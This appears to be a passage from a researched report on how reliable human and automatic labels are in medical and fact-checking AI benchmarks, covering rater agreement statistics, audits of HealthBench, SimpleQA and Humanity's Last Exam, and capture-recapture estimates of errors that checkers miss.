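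At least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported" for 3,402 statements. Agreement on these was between 31% and 34% across both kinds of summary and both kinds of statement, and the clinicians chose three different labels for 478 of them. These published figures imply that all three chose "not supported" for only roughly one in 15 of the 3,402. They agreed that something was wrong more often than this, because some of the clinicians who didn't choose "not supported" chose "not addressed", which also signals a problem.

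In such cases, a majority vote can overrule the one clinician who found a contradicting note. Niwa and colleagues used a rule that avoids this.

Chung and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker, VeriFact, and compared its verdicts with the final labels. On the AI-written summaries, its best versions matched the labels for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of sentences. Pairs of clinicians had agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. The researchers suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

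That comparison favors VeriFact because voting has already removed many mistakes from the final labels, whereas either clinician may be wrong when two disagree. In a study by Philipp and colleagues, doctors agreed with one another 84.1% of the time, but each agreed with the majority of the other nine 88.3% of the time. The best automatic judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the full panel's majority 87.8% of the time. That is higher than the doctors' agreement with one another, which is the usual comparison, but about equal to their agreement with the majority, which is the fairer one.

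Asgari and colleagues looked for invented and missing information in 450 notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written from transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations. Their doctors found invented content in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.5%). They classed 84 of these errors as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.5%), including 286 major omissions.

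Invented content was major in 44% of cases, compared with 17% for omissions, but there were over three times as many major omissions as major inventions. Panels that check only what a note contains can't find omissions, and neither can VeriFact.

In Asgari and colleagues' study, the senior clinician settled only the cases where the two reviewers disagreed. If both reviewers missed the same invented symptom, the study's count of 191 hallucinations doesn't include it.

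### High agreement on rare errors

When errors are as rare as in those notes, two doctors can agree on nearly every sentence and still disagree about most of the errors. Here is an invented example with 1,000 sentences:

| | Doctor B flags it | Doctor B accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A flags it | 5 | 10 |
| Doctor A accepts it | 10 | 975 |

The doctors agree on 980 sentences, or 98%. But of the 25 sentences that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only five.

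Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Each doctor flags 1.5% of the sentences. If they picked those sentences at random, both would flag 0.015 × 0.015 of them and both would accept 0.985 × 0.985, for a total chance agreement of 97.05%. So

κ = (0.98 − 0.9705) ÷ (1 − 0.9705) ≈ 0.32.

That is low, despite the 98% raw agreement.

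Real panels show the same effect. In Philipp and colleagues' study, doctors agreed with each other on 89.1% of the answers from the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, which got few right. They agreed on 82.9% of the answers from a larger version of Gemma, which were more evenly split between right and wrong. Yet kappa was slightly lower for the weaker model (0.62 vs. 0.66).

Some researchers dislike kappa because it is sensitive to how common each label is. Chung and colleagues used another measure, Gwet's AC1, partly for that reason. For the invented table above, AC1 is 0.98, which again hides the problem. In VeriFact's data, AC1 was 0.88 for all single claims from AI-written summaries but 0.09 for those that someone had marked "not supported". A table of what each doctor flagged is still needed, because no single number gives the same information.

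Such a table also allows an estimate of how many errors both doctors missed. Suppose all the flags in the example are correct. Doctor A caught five of the 15 errors that Doctor B found, or a third. If they worked independently, A probably caught about a third of all the errors. Since A found 15, there should be about 45 in total. The two doctors together found 25, so about 20 more are among the 975 sentences that both accepted, which a tie-breaker would never see.

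Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low for human graders, because errors that one doctor misses are often hard for the other to see too. Flagging correct statements as errors would raise the estimate.

### HealthBench

For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, doctors write down in advance what a good answer should contain, and an automatic judge checks new answers against that list, so the doctors don't have to grade every answer. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). National Law Review's *HealthBench* gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria.

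Each criterion carries up to 10 points, positive for something desirable and negative for an error or a danger. The score for one answer is

score = points from all criteria met ÷ highest possible positive points.

For the warfarin question, a doctor might give 7 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting paracetamol instead, and −8 for calling ibuprofen safe. The maximum is 10 points, so an answer that suggests paracetamol but also calls ibuprofen safe gets (3 − 8) ÷ 10, or −0.5.

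An error costs nothing if no criterion mentions it. If the doctor had forgotten the negative criterion, the same answer would have scored 0.3.

To test the automatic judge, GPT-4.1, OpenAI also had physicians decide whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalyzed these 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. By OpenAI's measure, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1.

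The physicians judged 77% of criteria to be met, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. If every case is treated as having two physicians, kappa is roughly 0.36. When one physician judged a criterion met, the other agreed about 85% of the time, but only about half the time when the first judged it unmet. Many of the criteria cover what an answer should do, such as ask for more information, so not all of these disagreements are about facts.

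Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also disagreed about equally often inside and outside their own specialty, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess specialties from the cases each physician had graded.

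Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked relevant details, compared with 13.4% of cases where medicine itself has no clear answer and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Describing cases better should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although this factor explains only about 3% of it. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data don't measure how often physicians would disagree with themselves.

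With a very small panel, the choice of doctor can affect the results. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges unanimously approved 31 answers. One clinician agreed with 84% of these verdicts and a stricter one with 74%, a difference of about three answers.

OpenAI asked physicians to improve on its models' answers. They improved on answers from its September 2024 models but not on those from its April 2025 models. OpenAI measured improvement using HealthBench's criteria, so correcting an error that no criterion covered would not have raised an answer's score.

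### Newer panels and mistakes in their criteria

*JHealthBench-L*, published by Hisada, Orimo and colleagues in November 2026, adapts 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. An AI model drafted the changes, a specialist accepted or revised them, and two other doctors reviewed the result. The specialists rewrote 4.4% of the grading criteria from scratch, and both reviewers approved 93.6% without comment.

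Over a third of the corrected problems were already in HealthBench and had nothing to do with Japan. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice. In another case, one criterion awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and another deducted 10 for stopping it. Agreement on whether an answer meets such a criterion can't show that the criterion is right.

Some criteria are correct in one country and wrong in another. One criterion for a conversation about chest pain rewarded answers that gave Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion, but 48 met it after the doctors replaced those numbers with Japan's 119.

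The two reviewing doctors also graded model answers. They agreed on 75.6% of these verdicts (kappa 0.51) before the researchers resolved the disagreements. All nine automatic judges tested matched the final labels better than the doctors had matched each other. As with VeriFact, that comparison favors the automatic judges.

HealthBench Professional, another successor, contains 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). For *Position* (2026), researchers compared its 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines:

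| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline supports it | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline says the evidence is lacking | 9 |
| Not a medical claim | 150 |

Just under 3% of the medical criteria contradicted a guideline. An AI system did most of the comparison, and the researchers checked its work by hand and allowed for an error rate of up to 3%. Guidelines can also be out of date. Still, this check is better evidence of whether the criteria are correct than another round of agreement scores would be.

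Other recent benchmarks have rules meant to prevent problems with their criteria. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) allows only one behavior per criterion and bars doctors from settling disputes in which they have a direct conflict of interest. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each and gives no credit to answers that meet too few.

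In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), doctors took a median of 18 minutes per case to write criteria for an AI note-taking tool, and a second clinician then repeated the process. One clinician complained that the criteria tended to be too generic, especially for treatment plans. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to catch criteria that fail to express what the doctor meant. The doctor picks the best and worst of several notes, and the researchers check whether the criteria score the best note above the worst. If the doctor has overlooked an error in the best note, the criteria can pass this test and still reward the error.

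### More errors caught, or only more agreement?

How often physicians agree depends partly on the cases they judge. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other on 67% to 92% of verdicts, depending on the kind of case. A panel can look reliable because its cases are easy or because all its doctors learned the same outdated advice.

A majority vote can hide how much physicians disagree. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), agreement among three physicians was only 0.57 (kappa), but an automatic judge matched their majority verdict on 96.2% of items. The 96.2% figure doesn't measure how many errors the majority missed.

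Answering that question requires evidence beyond the panel's own votes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians recomputed the answers to medical calculations without seeing the existing labels. The researchers chose calculations where the original label and a newly computed one differed most. Because a doctor can work out the right answer to a calculation again, this method can expose a wrong label even if everyone had accepted it. But only one physician recomputed each answer, and labels that were wrong in both versions never came up for review.

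Planting errors in the answers a panel reviews would directly measure its detection rate. In *DeepFact*, specialists working alone missed over a quarter of the planted errors, though doctors might do better or worse. Asgari and colleagues had prepared notes with known fabrications and omissions to test whether a second AI pass would correct them. If they had also mixed those notes into their doctors' ordinary work, they could have measured how many of the errors two reviewers and a senior clinician catch.

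## Factual errors that remain after assisted checking

Planting errors in a panel's work shows how many go undetected, but not why people accept them. Some errors survive because no person looks at them, such as those in sentences an AI fact-checker is confident about. Others survive after a rater, an AI assistant and sometimes an expert have checked them.

Huang and colleagues listed 22 kinds of error that AI agents make in research reports and grouped them by stage of work. Agents make collection errors when they gather evidence, analysis errors when they interpret it, and generalization errors when they draw conclusions that go beyond it. The list came from errors that people had noticed, so we can't tell from it which kinds they miss most often, but its examples show why some errors are hard to catch even with the right page open.

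### Collection errors

A real source that doesn't support the claim takes more work to catch than an invented one, which is fairly easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. One report stated that 75% of the American participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV, and cited a press release from the drug's maker. The press release exists, but it covers other groups of patients and mentions neither the trial nor the 75%. Other studies had found similar preferences, so the number would sound right to anyone who knew the field.

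The expert labeled this sentence as contradicted, partly because the trial was due to run until December 2025. However, researchers can publish interim results before a trial ends. The expert's evidence shows that the citation is wrong but doesn't show that the number is wrong.

For one of their planted errors, Huang and colleagues swapped two real studies of antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each was credited with the other's finding. A rater who only checks that both studies exist and cover the right topic would accept the sentence.

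The evidence can also be incomplete. A report may cite one trial accurately and leave out a larger analysis that contradicts it. A rater who opens the cited trial won't notice the omission, because the report describes that trial correctly. In other cases, nobody has published the evidence needed to check a claim, and neither a rater with a web browser nor an AI verifier that searches the literature can run an experiment to get it.

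Evidence also goes out of date. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, labels as true the claim that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Research from 2011 supports that label. A 2024 study with longer follow-up linked the medication to a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer study covers a broader range of conditions, so the label may still be right for the claim as worded. But a rater in 2026 who finds only the older research will be more confident than the evidence justifies. Recording the date of each verdict would at least help later users see which labels to check again.

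### Analysis errors

Some false sentences contain a number that appears in the source, and a rater who searches for the number may stop checking once they find it. One report stated that positive emotions such as hope went with higher engagement among language learners (a correlation of 0.798), while negative emotions such as anxiety reduced participation. The source study does contain the 0.798, but it measured "achievement emotions" as a single quantity and didn't separate positive from negative ones.

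Claims that combine several sources are even harder to check. Suppose one paper reports that a method scored 80% and another reports that a rival scored 75%, but they used different test questions. These scores don't support the claim that the first method outperforms its rival. A rater can confirm that both numbers are correct and still miss the error, because it lies in the comparison.

Checkers can also miss one wrong word in a long sentence. In one example, a report described several collections of questions that researchers had used to test an AI agent as "multi-hop", meaning that the questions require combining several facts. The best AI verifier in the study correctly confirmed that the researchers had used these collections and scored the answers with a language model. But it overlooked that one collection, Natural Questions, mostly contains questions that need only one fact.

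### Generalization errors

A report on scheduling construction projects called reinforcement learning the most promising approach for changing conditions. The expert found recent reviews that described the approach as promising, but no systematic comparison with the alternatives that supported the word "most", and so labeled the sentence inconclusive.

Leaving out a qualifier can mislead as much as a false statement. A report may imply that a method works for every language when it works only for those with little training data. Or it may announce a 50% improvement without adding that performance rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. The 50% is correct, so comparing it with the source won't expose the problem. The rater has to notice what is missing, which requires some idea of what a reader needs to know.

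### Mistakes that rater and assistant share

Any of these errors is much harder to catch when the assistant makes the same mistake as the rater, as happened with 16 of the 143 hidden claims in the first audit by Huang and colleagues. A single misleading page that both rely on is enough to cause this.

One report stated that researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts. It cited a paper that attributes this idea to an earlier paper. The AI verifier found the matching sentence in the cited paper and accepted the claim. An expert checked the earlier paper and found that its authors had used existing language models as judges and had not trained any such model. Showing a rater the quotation from the cited paper would have made the false claim look well supported.

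### Errors in datasets that had already passed several checks

OpenAI tried to prevent such errors in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that developers use to test what models know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. One person wrote each question and supplied an answer with a link, and another person answered it without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the links led to at least two different websites.

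A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as not matching the reference answers, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The grader had made 15 mistakes and the third person 13. The other 28 mismatches came from real problems with the questions or their reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3%.

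The most common problems were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradicted each other, and questions with more than one correct answer. One question was about the distance between two cities, but it was unclear whether that meant by road or by air. Another was about the year John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce appeared at a Canadian exhibition, but the car had appeared there in both 2014 and 2015.

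The 3% error rate covers only problems that led the third person to a different answer. If all three people relied on the same incorrect Wikipedia article, their answers would match. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Requiring a second website helps, but websites often copy from one another.

Google researchers later cleaned the dataset and found more problems. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, describe how they reduced it to 1,000 questions. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with errors. They removed near-duplicates, for example, and questions whose sources restrict how AI companies may use their pages. When they began to look for conflicting sources, 1,218 questions were left. They compared the original links with the answers of several AI models that could search the web, and removed two groups:

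- 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers;
- 44 questions with numerical answers on which the sources didn't agree to within 5%.

Together these make up 11.9% of the 1,218 questions. The true share of faulty questions could be higher, because the researchers corrected some answers instead of removing the question, or lower, because a mistake by one of the AI models could make a sound question look disputed. In the final set, they also corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required, and fixed or deleted dead or irrelevant links.

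OpenAI's estimate could be correct despite the gap between 3% and 11.9%. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had answered incorrectly. A model is marked incorrect if it gives the true answer to a question whose reference answer is false, so selecting hard questions also selects faulty ones. Suppose 3 of 100 questions have false reference answers, and the models fail those 3 and 37 of the others. Keeping only the 40 failed questions raises the share of faulty ones from 3% to 7.5%.

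The same effect probably contributed to the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The organizers accepted questions only if leading models had failed them. Experts then reviewed the questions but didn't have to verify a solution completely if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organizers also invited the public to report errors and audited two samples of the questions. They estimated that experts disagreed with the reference answers 15.4% of the time.

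In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to re-examine the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its review.

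Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) have since reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts assessed every question, answer and written solution, AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
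| Passed after repairs | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong. Many repairs may have changed only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score. The test results allow an estimate of how many questions had a fault that did matter. If a model's score on the unchanged questions stays the same, then

gain on the whole exam = share of questions changed × gain on the changed questions.

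OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole exam and 38.04 on questions where the experts had changed the question or the answer. Dividing the first gain by the second gives 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So the experts apparently changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the exam, excluding questions with images, which weren't tested. Some of those changes only fixed notation, but the 689 uncertain questions could contain more faults.

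The biology results are roughly consistent with FutureHouse's. Among biology and medicine questions that didn't pass unchanged, 38.2% had an invalid answer. If questions in these subjects passed at the same rate as the whole exam, about 28% of them would have an invalid answer. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both audits used AI models and Zhai and colleagues knew about earlier audits when they began.

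Most of the faulty answers were simply wrong, but some faults involved an unstated condition. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words for the main model to accept or reject. The question was how often the main model should accept a proposal if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers when proposing words and when checking them. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which follows from the algorithm. The original answer describes what happens on real hardware, so part of the fault may lie with the question, which didn't specify whether it was about theory or practice.

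In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers couldn't decide whether most of the disputed answers were valid. This was partly because they chose to limit repairs to subjects in which they thought experts could reliably settle what was correct. Still, adding another expert won't produce a reliable label if the experts disagree because they lack evidence.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

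These audits count only the errors that somebody noticed. Researchers can estimate how many others remain from the overlap between the errors that two people find separately, as in the earlier example of two doctors. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, after its use in counting animals. Software engineers have used it since the 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a program.

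If two raters find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, with *m* in common, the total number is about

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Suppose Dana finds 24 errors in a long report and Eli finds 20, of which 12 are the same. The estimated total is 24 × 20 ÷ 12, or 40. Together they found 32 different errors, so there are about 8 that neither of them found.

Small overlaps make the estimate unreliable. If Dana and Eli had only 8 errors in common, the estimated total would be 60, and if they had none in common, the formula would give no answer. A standard correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives about 39 for the original example and still works when the overlap is zero.

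The formula assumes that one rater is no more likely to find an error if the other has found it. This assumption fails when both raters use the same AI assistant, because it points them to the same errors. In an invented example with 100 errors, each rater has a 50% chance of finding any given error without help. The assistant flags 60 of the 100 errors. With its help, each rater finds 90% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the others.

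| | No assistant | Same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each rater finds | 50 | 62 |
| Errors both find | 25 | 50 |
| Errors at least one finds | 75 | 74 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 77 |
| Estimated errors left | 25 | 3 |
| Actual errors left | 25 | 26 |

Each rater catches more errors with the assistant, but the raters as a group catch no more than before. The estimated number of remaining errors is close to zero, even though the group has missed a quarter of the errors.

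The size of this bias depends on how much the chance of detection varies from one error to another. If two equally skilled raters work separately but find the same errors easy or hard, then on average

estimated total ≈ actual total ÷ (1 + *v*²),

where *v* is the standard deviation of the detection chances divided by their mean. In the example with the assistant, *v*² is about 0.306, and 100 ÷ 1.306 gives 77. Unassisted raters also find some errors easier than others, so their estimates tend to be too low as well. A shared assistant makes this worse when it makes easy errors easier and leaves the hard ones alone, or makes raters less likely to look for them.

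The 143 hidden claims in the study by Huang and colleagues make it possible to test the formula on real data. If each correct verdict counts as a find, the formula should give a total of 143. The comparison is between the expert and the first AI verifier, before and after the expert saw the AI's objections:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 87 | 115 |
| AI right | 104 | 104 |
| Both right | 64 | 96 |
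| Estimated total | 141 | 125 |
| Estimated claims neither got right | 14 | 2 |
| Actual claims neither got right | 16 | 20 |

Before the audit, the estimate was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because there were so few claims, but it suggests that the experts and the AI were making largely separate mistakes. After the audit, the experts were much more accurate, but the estimate was useless. Most of the new agreement came from experts adopting the AI's correct verdicts, which gives no information about the claims that both got wrong. The actual number of those claims rose by four because the AI led experts to change four correct verdicts.

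A developer who wants to estimate the remaining errors should record which errors the rater and the AI each find before either sees the other's work. The rater can then use the AI's findings to improve the labels. Giving two raters different assistants would help less if both assistants search the same websites or were trained on similar data.

Separate checking also misses any false statement that agrees with every source available to both checkers. Such a statement adds nothing to *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*, so the estimated total doesn't include it.

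## How corrected labels change the scores of automatic judges

A wrong reference label lowers the score of any automatic judge that gets the item right. As models improved, researchers began to suspect that many of the judges' apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels.

They usually check this in four steps:

1. Run one or more strong models on items that people have already labeled.
2. Collect the items where a model's verdict differs from the stored label.
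3. Have people decide who was right in each dispute.
4. Correct the labels that were wrong, and score the judges again.

This takes much less work than re-checking a whole dataset. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) also uses models as a first filter to direct people to suspicious items in datasets of sentences translated into formal logic.

### SAFE and the FActScore labels

SAFE, an automatic fact-checker from Google DeepMind, splits an answer into individual facts and looks them up with Google. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore. SAFE agreed with the labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-checked 100 randomly chosen disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

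If SAFE was right in 76% of all its disagreements with the FActScore raters, and if every label they agreed on was correct, then it was right about 93% of the time (72% + 0.76 × 28%). Some of the disagreements decided in SAFE's favor may come from a change in the rules, though, because the raters had followed instructions to check facts against Wikipedia alone.

The 93% is also a poor guide to accuracy on harder material. When Huang and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-4.1 on their set of claims from long research reports, it judged only 55.9% correctly, less than the roughly 59% it would have scored by marking every claim as supported.

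### How many labels are wrong

For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues re-checked labels in four datasets from the TRUE benchmark. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, and the label shows whether the second is consistent with the first. In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the second text was "She is the nominee in 2016." The item's label in the dataset was "inconsistent".

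GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged 160 items from each dataset using four differently worded prompts, and the researchers combined the results into one verdict per item. Two of the researchers then labeled the disputed items without seeing the original label or the models' verdict, and discussed the cases where they disagreed.

| Dataset | Disputes (of 160 items) | Models right | Share of labels found wrong |
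|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (claims based on Wikipedia) | 28 | 13 | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 6.2% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 13.1% |

The counts and the last row are calculated from the published percentages. Correcting the 84 labels raises the models' combined accuracy from 71.6% to 84.7%.

Replacing every disputed label with the models' verdict, without a human check, would still have introduced more errors (98) than it fixed (84). The models' confidence helps to identify which disputed labels are wrong, since over two-thirds of them were wrong when confidence was above 95%.

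It also matters who settles the disputes. The two authors agreed on 75.7% of items before discussing them and 93.2% afterward. Nahum and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk crowdworkers label 400 of the items, and rejected nearly half of the submissions as careless. Even in the accepted submissions, workers agreed barely more than they would have by chance (kappa 0.07), so a vote among them could not have settled many disputes.

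Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, allowed for a third possibility, that an item has no clear answer. They pooled 1,749 items from 14 datasets in which a judge decides whether a document supports a statement. Four models gave verdicts with reasons, and at least one disagreed with the label on 40% of the items. A smaller model then assessed whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and sound, which left 344 items for people to inspect.

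Two of the authors read the model's reasoning for each of these items. They recorded whether it was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. The results were:

- 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749 items);
- 159 ambiguous items (9.1%);
- 68 mistakes by the models.

One ambiguous item depended on whether the reader knew that the Red Devils are Manchester United. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of items, so they reviewed many items again. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and balanced the labels.

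### New scores and new rankings

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels, removed the 159 ambiguous items and scored nine judges again. They left out the four models that had raised the disputes. The table shows the five judges that had ranked highest before the changes. The scores are macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported statements:

| Judge | Score before | Score after | Rank before → after |
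|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 |

Every judge scored higher, partly because removing ambiguous items made the test easier. If we treat these scores as accuracies, removing those items accounts for about half of o1's gain, and correcting labels accounts for the other half.

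With corrected labels, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind it. Its exact rank is less informative, because only 1.7 points separate third place from sixth and each score has a sampling error of about one point.

The researchers' selection of items also put MiniCheck at a disadvantage. They inspected an item only if at least one of four large general-purpose models had disputed its label. If MiniCheck alone disputed a label, the label stayed even if it was wrong. The researchers therefore examined more of the disputes from judges that reason like the four large models.

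The same selection could explain a result that Seo and colleagues call unintuitive. On the ambiguous items, scored with their original labels, o1 got only 9.4, behind the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5 and MiniCheck at 30.9. These items were in the set because a strong model had contradicted their labels, so another strong model was bound to do badly on them. Seo and colleagues instead suspect that the datasets differ in how they treat ambiguous cases.

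In the study by Nahum and colleagues, correcting the labels moved GPT-4 from third to first among nine models and raised its AUC from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. It had apparently learned the raters' mistakes. Among the items with wrong labels, 58% were consistent with their source, but DeBERTa-v3 accepted only 36%, which had raised its score under the original labels.

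GPT-4 had an advantage too, because it had helped to choose the disputes. There were only two possible labels, so every correction changed a label to the one GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had reached together, and their combined score could not fall. The AUCs of Llama 3 and Mistral, which had no part in choosing the disputes, also rose by about 0.1, so the corrections probably didn't just reflect quirks of GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

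A fair ranking requires auditing the disputes of every judge being compared, because judges with similar scores often object to different items. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with a version of MiniCheck on 14 datasets. Their average balanced accuracies were close, at 76.2% and 77.4%. Yet on five of the datasets, the two judges agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported. Auditing one judge's disputes would have led to different corrections than auditing the other's. Godbole and Jia assumed the human labels were accurate, which they name as a limitation.

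### Disputes that people can't settle

Corrected scores also depend on how researchers count unclear cases. Huang and colleagues tested their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, on three older datasets besides their own benchmark and re-checked the cases where it disagreed with the datasets' labels.

On SciFact, the automatic judge disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, for an initial accuracy of 84.6%. The researchers first checked whether the abstract supplied with each claim supported the label, and in 12 cases it didn't. For example, the dataset labeled as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported only that common variants of the gene showed no convincing association, and its data suggested that a rare variant might raise the risk.

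Experts then compared the dataset's reasoning with the verifier's for the other 17 disputes, without knowing which was which. They preferred the dataset's in six cases and the verifier's in four, and were not confident enough to decide in seven.

The published estimate of 94.7% counts the verifier as correct in all 12 mismatches. It also assumes that the verifier was right in 40% of the other 17 disputes, or about seven, because it was right in four of the ten that the experts could decide. That makes 159 + 12 + 7 = 178 correct verdicts out of 188.

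An abstract that doesn't support a label shows that the label lacks evidence, but the verifier could still be wrong. Different ways of counting give quite different results:

| What counts as correct, besides the 159 agreements | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the 4 disputes where experts preferred the verifier | 86.7% |
| The published method | 94.7% |
| Every dispute except the 6 where experts preferred the dataset | 96.8% |

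On Factcheck-Bench, the verifier disagreed with 36 of 200 labels. The re-check raised its estimated accuracy from 82.0% to 93.0%, which corresponds to 22 disputes decided in its favor. But the paper also says that 32 of the 36 disagreements probably reflect problems with the labels, which would raise accuracy to 98.0%, and it doesn't explain the difference. Some of the 32 may have involved claims too vague to count for either side, such as the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s. Others were plain errors, such as a label that accepted the claim that a Supreme Court decision striking down a New York restriction on carrying guns was seen as a setback for gun rights supporters.

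The largest correction was on ExpertQA, where the verifier's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels. The researchers judged 14 of these 90 sentences impossible to check and gave a random 30 of the other 76 to experts, who agreed with the verifier on 28. Applying that rate to all 76 would raise the verifier's accuracy from 55% to about 97%, with the 14 uncheckable sentences excluded. However, the experts could use language models, so their verdicts may not be independent of AI.

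### Errors that the judge and the labels share

Checking only disagreements has the more basic flaw of missing items where the judge and the label are both wrong. Suppose a judge matches 850 of 1,000 labels, and people side with it in 90 of the 150 disagreements. It appears to be 94% accurate. But if 30 of the 850 matching labels are wrong, its true accuracy is 91%.

In general, let *N* be the number of items, *A* the number of agreements, *W* the number of disputes the judge wins, and *S* the number of errors it shares with the labels. If people settle every dispute correctly, then

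apparent accuracy = (*A* + *W*) ÷ *N*

true accuracy = (*A* + *W* − *S*) ÷ *N*.

Since *S* can't be negative, this kind of audit can only overstate a judge's accuracy.

In the first audit of DeepFact's 143 hidden claims, checking only the disputes between the AI verifier and the experts would have put the verifier's accuracy at 83.9%. Its true accuracy was 72.7%, because that check would have missed 16 errors the verifier shared with the experts. These claims were deliberately difficult, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary data.

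Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of *S* from the dispute counts. If the judge and the original raters make their mistakes independently, then

*S* × (*A* − *S*) = *W* × *L*,

where *L* is the number of disputes the judge loses. In the invented example, *S* would be about 6. For the data from Nahum and colleagues, applying the formula to each dataset gives about 22 shared errors in total, which would lower the models' corrected accuracy from 84.7% to about 81%. As with other capture-recapture estimates, the real number is probably higher.

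Shared errors matter most for detection rates. Most of the wrong labels these audits found were false alarms, where the original rater had rejected a statement that the source supported. False alarms made up 58% of the wrong labels in the study by Nahum and colleagues. The published counts from Seo and colleagues imply that they made up at least 69 of 117.

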